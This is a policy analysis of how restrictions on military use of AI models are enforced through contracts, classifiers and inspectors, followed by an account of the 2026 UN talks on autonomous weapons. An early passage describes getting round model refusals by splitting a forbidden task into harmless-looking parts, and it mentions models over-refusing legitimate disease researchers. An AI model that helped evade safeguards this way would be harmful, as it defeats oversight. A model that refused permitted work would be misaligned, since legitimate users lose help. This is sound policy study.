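If an intelligence unit connected Claude to a program that passes coordinates to armed drones, and nobody checked the coordinates, Anthropic would receive no prompt or log that revealed it. The operators and the contractor who built the connection would know, but secrecy rules might prevent them from telling the company. If, to use invented rates, insiders recognised half of all such breaches, Anthropic heard about a fifth of those, and it could prove and act on half of what it heard, one breach in twenty would have any consequence. Each of these steps is a real obstacle to enforcement.

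Suppliers also now take a risk when they question how the military uses their technology. In his assessment, Michael counted it against Anthropic that its leadership had done so during active operations, and other suppliers have presumably noticed.

A clause can still influence people inside the department and its contractors. Contractors generally try to keep to their contracts, and a military lawyer who finds a forbidden use in a plan has a reason to object. The department was determined to remove two clauses, which suggests it thought they would have some effect.

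OpenAI's classifiers may catch some breaches that a contract alone would miss. But they examine requests, and the same request can serve different purposes. An instruction to rank 40 sites by military value might come from an exercise, from an analyst with two hours to study each site, or from a program that will strike the first ten automatically. False alarms would also take up staff time. If 100 of a million daily requests broke the rules, and a classifier caught 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest, cleared staff would have about 1,090 alerts to review each day, 92% of them false. At five minutes per alert, that would occupy about 11 people full time.

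Refusals that a developer trains into a model need no monitoring, because they remain in the model wherever it runs. But without a way to identify users, a model will sometimes refuse people with legitimate requests, as the disease researchers found. Users with bad intentions can also get around refusals by dividing a forbidden task into parts that look harmless.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Hegseth's response to Anthropic makes this threat less credible, because he ordered the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months and had considered compelling it by law. A supplier that withdrew its model during a war could expect similar treatment. OpenAI is also more exposed than Anthropic to the appeals court's reasoning about updates, because it says it can update its classifiers while the department is using the system. This ability helps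 a supplier enforce its terms, but it could also make the supplier look like a risk.

An independent inspector with a security clearance could avoid this conflict, because the supplier would not need access to secret work. Claude Gov already recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not read, and an inspector could have examined the riskiest prompts along with a random sample of the rest. If one use in 1,000 broke the terms, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one breach. The inspector could report the number of breaches to Congress and tell the supplier only which term the department had broken. But to recognise a breach, the inspector would need records of what happened after the model answered, including whether a person reviewed a proposed target and for how long.

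## Human control in the United Nations weapons talks

A treaty could hold many armed forces to the same minimum of human control, whereas a contract binds only one supplier and one customer, and a directive binds only one country's forces. States have discussed a treaty since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in September 2026 their experts agreed on the most detailed text so far. The text is not binding, and Russia and the United States, which both oppose new binding rules, had a large influence on its final wording.

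### How the convention works

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. Its rules on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols that states join individually. States can use the convention to act on a weapon early, as they did in 1995 when they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely.

In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's members are mostly diplomats who speak for their governments. The parties set the group's mandate and hold a review conference every five years.

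The group and the parties both decide by consensus, so any one state can block a text. Supporters of a disputed clause have to soften it until no state objects, or drop it. The same rule covers procedure. The parties planned three days for their 2025 meeting, but it lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

On 3 September 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph about making and acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

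Deciding by consensus keeps the main military powers in the talks, and a rule they accept would cover most of the weapons that matter. But as Human Rights Watch (2025) objects, India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used it to block treaty negotiations. The talks have produced texts that the main powers accept largely because the texts require little of them.

### The eleven principles of 2019

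In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. In them, it affirmed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to machines. It also called for a responsible chain of human command, legal reviews of new weapons and safeguards against theft by terrorists, and it warned against describing the technology as if it were human.

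The principles are vague about what the human has to do. They state that "human-machine interaction" should ensure that a weapon is used lawfully, and that this interaction may take various forms at various stages of the weapon's life. A live video link, careful planning or thorough software testing could each satisfy this. No principle requires an operator to understand a weapon or be able to stop it. The United States helped draft the principles and has cited them ever since, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point.

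### What changed between the drafts and the report

In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so that states could discuss the content of a treaty without agreeing to have one. Over three years, In den Bosch revised a "rolling text" between rounds of talks. On the last evening he proposed to "stop the clock" so that the group could continue past its deadline. Delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September.

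The table compares the adopted report with GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, and a later draft from July 2026. The entries for the adopted report are based on the chair's explanations and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

| Subject | Earlier wording | Report of September 2026 | What the change permits |
|---|---|---|---|
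| Which weapons count | Weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention | Weapons that are "capable of" this, whatever their purpose | Little; it closes a loophole |
| Targets set in advance | An operator who sets the target's parameters does not exempt the weapon | The same for a category of targets, but apparently not for a "specific group" that personnel chose | A weapon sent against a chosen formation can fall outside the text |
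| The human part | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", in the chair's summary | A state can deny that it accepted "human control" |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law, or law "applicable in armed conflict" in the chair's summary | States can leave peacetime human rights law aside |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted | A lawful attack needs no further justification |
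| Design | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | References to design and development deleted | Designers can leave the means of control to the users |
| Making and trading | States "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply | Deleted | The text restricts the use of such weapons, not their manufacture or sale |
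| Technical quality | Weapons must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (July) | Deleted; people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects | A state need not show that the weapon meets any of the four standards |

A 2025 draft of the definition covered weapons that "select and engage" targets. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) describes how the chair restored the word "identify" in December. This narrows the definition, because a weapon has to identify, select and engage targets to be covered. If software at a headquarters identified tanks as targets and passed that information to a munition that chose among them, a government could argue that the munition itself was not autonomous.

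The September report is firmer than several national policies in defining weapons by their capability. The chair put on record that the definition does not depend on what a weapon was designed for or on its main function, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals to add such conditions. The German defence ministry's definition covers only weapons intended primarily to use lethal force against people. Germany still joined the consensus, so it has accepted a wider definition in Geneva than the one its defence ministry uses.

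The exception for a "specific group of targets", by contrast, narrows what the text covers. In a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair explains that the phrase means a group chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, "for example, a particular formation". A class of targets from which the weapon picks its own does not count. The American directive separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons at the same point and in similar words. A munition sent against one column of tanks would therefore probably be exempt from the text's requirements for control, although its software would decide which vehicle to hit. If a civilian recovery truck had joined the column, only the general law of war would protect its driver.

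The change in the order of the words "judgement" and "control" probably mattered to the United States, which in March 2026 refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". In the phrase "control and human judgment", which the chair and the Turkish delegate both used in September, "human" describes only "judgment". The United States can therefore say that it accepted some kind of control, perhaps through software limits, and human judgment at some point.

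The December draft also listed measures that make the phrase more specific. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's intervention. They should also ensure that they can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "or", a munition that nobody can call off would meet this last measure if it destroyed itself after, say, 40 minutes.

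The loss of the four technical standards is the most damaging change for anyone who has to supervise such a weapon. The chair had already softened a related sentence, saying it is difficult to ensure that people understand something. The revised text requires only that they be able to understand it. A manual the commander has never read may meet that requirement, which would leave Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition unmet.

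Governments disagree even about what the remaining words mean. Before the report was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and judgment create no standard beyond existing law and do not require "constant direct human control". It added that a weapon may act autonomously within limits that a person authorised beforehand. Turkey can therefore support the report without changing how it builds or uses its weapons.

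### Was the text diluted in the last hours?

Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that three years of work, including the definition and the protection of civilians, had been considerably diluted in the last hours of the talks. Fersen (2026) cites her remarks in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* and adds that the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording into the night. The United States mainly wanted more leeway in the passages on human judgment.

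The record supports part of this claim. The four technical standards were still in the draft that the chair presented on Thursday 3 September, so they were removed in the last two days. Austria, which wants a treaty, later told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. But campaigners had lost some of the strongest provisions well before the final night. The limit to military targets was gone by July, and the paragraph on manufacture was gone by Thursday morning.

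The United States described its purpose differently. On the Thursday its delegate praised the draft's balance and said that the remaining work was technical. He argued that the text had to state the law accurately for states that belong to different treaties. This is a fair reason to correct a sentence that presents a treaty duty as binding on all states. It does not explain why the reference to a weapon's reliability had to be removed, because a state can promise to build reliable weapons whichever treaties it has joined.

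Van Rooijen did not reject the result altogether. Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) quotes her as saying the "decisive point" is that the report confirms such weapons need human control.

### The positions and their reasons

The United States opposes any fixed threshold of control. A Lieber Institute article lists three arguments that American delegates repeat: existing law already requires human judgment in distinction, proportionality and precautions; fixed standards would put forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore the standards; and commanders, operators and those who approve a weapon remain accountable throughout. The first argument, which Trabucco also makes, does not settle what a commander must know about a weapon that searches for targets on its own. The article is sympathetic to the American approach but warns that flexible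 judgment may become a formality without minimum rules for review, and it cites the 20-second checks reported from Gaza.

Russia agrees that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm attacks cause. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* also records his view that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion and that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. More accurate weapons might spare civilians, but if each state decides for itself what control means, no state can show that another has failed to exercise it.

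The states that want a treaty argue that this freedom is the problem. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches" that could undermine the law, and said that another round of discussion would not settle the questions the experts had left open. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations after the September session. Seventy of them are parties to the CCW, just over half of its members, which would have been enough to win an ordinary majority vote.

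The International Committee of the Red Cross supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations, but in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) it asked for two additions. One was its long-standing proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It cited the danger to wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it feared that police forces would adopt such weapons even though human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort.

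Its second addition would have restored the limit to objects that are military by nature. The committee gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but a weapon launched with the bus's description may find it after it has returned to carrying passengers. This is a practical objection to long searches even if the software recognises buses perfectly.

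The Red Cross called the draft sufficient even though it lacked both additions, presumably because even a weak text could open negotiations and be improved later. States then weakened the text further, and in November they did not open negotiations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked in a joint statement (Human Rights Watch, 2026) for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters.

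Procedure took up much of the week. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported diplomats as saying that some formal sittings were cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure. The conference never carried out its formal review of the convention. Stop Killer Robots complained that states had shut observers out of many discussions. Delegates argued over a few words through the last night and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

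The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner. The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. The talks have moved forward, since the mandate is now for the instrument itself rather than elements of one. But any party can still insist in 2028 that the result be a political declaration.

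The instrument's subject may also limit what it contains. According to Anews, it will address how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside "other possible measures". A duty to test weapons fits easily under the first part. A ban on targeting people would go beyond existing law, so its supporters would have to include it among the other measures, over the objections of states that see no need for new prohibitions.

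Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to act on a resolution to negotiate an instrument. It said 163 states had supported the resolution in October in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The full Assembly votes after the committee, and its resolutions of this kind do not bind states. It had adopted the previous year's resolution on 1 December 2025.

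Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that expressed support for a treaty during the conference, so the 163 may not all want a binding treaty now. Some governments evidently find it easier to vote for "an instrument" in New York than to commit to its legal form in Geneva.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, in a forum where no single state has a veto. After the CCW produced only limited rules on landmines in 1996, a group of states negotiated a complete ban outside it the next year, and another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a clear standard for its members and for companies that sell to them, but it would not cover the largest arsenals. It would also not meet the Dutch government's 2022 condition that every state actively developing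 such weapons take part.

### What the talks leave out

These talks do not cover the software behind most of the known cases of hasty approval. A program that ranks buildings for an analyst does not engage targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon under either the December draft or the September report, even if the analyst approves each building after 20 seconds. Any protocol built on the text would therefore not affect Lavender and Maven, as their users describe them.

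The December draft defined an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. This might cover the borderline case of a headquarters program that sends coordinates directly to a launcher. But a state could avoid the definition by having someone press a button between the program and the launcher. The definition therefore gives armed forces a reason to add a person, even one who lacks the time, evidence or authority to refuse.

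States discuss military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons elsewhere. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the secretary-general for a report focused on these uses, and informal exchanges about them followed in Geneva in 2026. States can use the exchanges to compare national practice and prepare later work, but not to make rules. At the expert group's own September session, the wider subject came up at a lunchtime side event, "Military AI Beyond Weapons", according to the programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

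The REAIM summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, also cover decision support. The Dutch government held the first in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a blueprint that calls for appropriate human involvement and for personnel who can understand, explain and trace an AI system's outputs. The blueprint goes further on explanation than the September report, partly because states could decline to endorse it, as China did. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them.

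The Dutch government also set up a Global Commission to advise on military AI. Its September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons and argues that armed forces should build responsibility into AI from the design stage onwards. A ministry that followed this advice would have to ask what the software shows an analyst before buying it. A year later, the experts in Geneva deleted design and development from their text. The two texts are not directly comparable, because the commission had a wider subject and did not need every military power to agree, but the deletion shows that the commission's advice had little influence on the last negotiations.

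### Traces of national advice

The evidence of influence on the talks is strongest for the Dutch councils. Ministers adopted their advice to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate other autonomous weapons, and took it to Geneva in 2022. The September text has the same two parts, and both Switzerland and the United States judged the draft by them. A Dutch ambassador also chaired the group for three years. But other states had proposed the same structure, and a chair has to find wording that every delegation will accept, so the councils' influence is certain only on the Dutch government's own position.

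The December draft's limits on target, time and area also match the councils' criteria, but the Red Cross is a more likely source for them. It had published a similar list before the councils reported, and it takes part in the talks directly. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes delegations discussing wording that the Red Cross had drafted. The draft also asks states to reduce automation bias, as the councils did, but nothing in the record connects the two requests.

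Other resemblances are weaker evidence of influence. The French ethics committee wanted only the chain of command to be able to change a weapon's mission, and the December draft has a similar rule, but no document shows that the rule came from the committee. The view that machines cannot bear responsibility was in the 2019 principles four years before it appeared in the German Ethics Council's report. British policy used the term "context-appropriate" in 2022, but no public evidence shows whether it came from the defence ministry's ethics panel.

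The American proposal of March 2026 uses the phrase "good faith human judgement and care", which recalls the Pentagon's AI principles. "Care" is the easiest word to trace, because the Pentagon added it to the Defense Innovation Board's wording.
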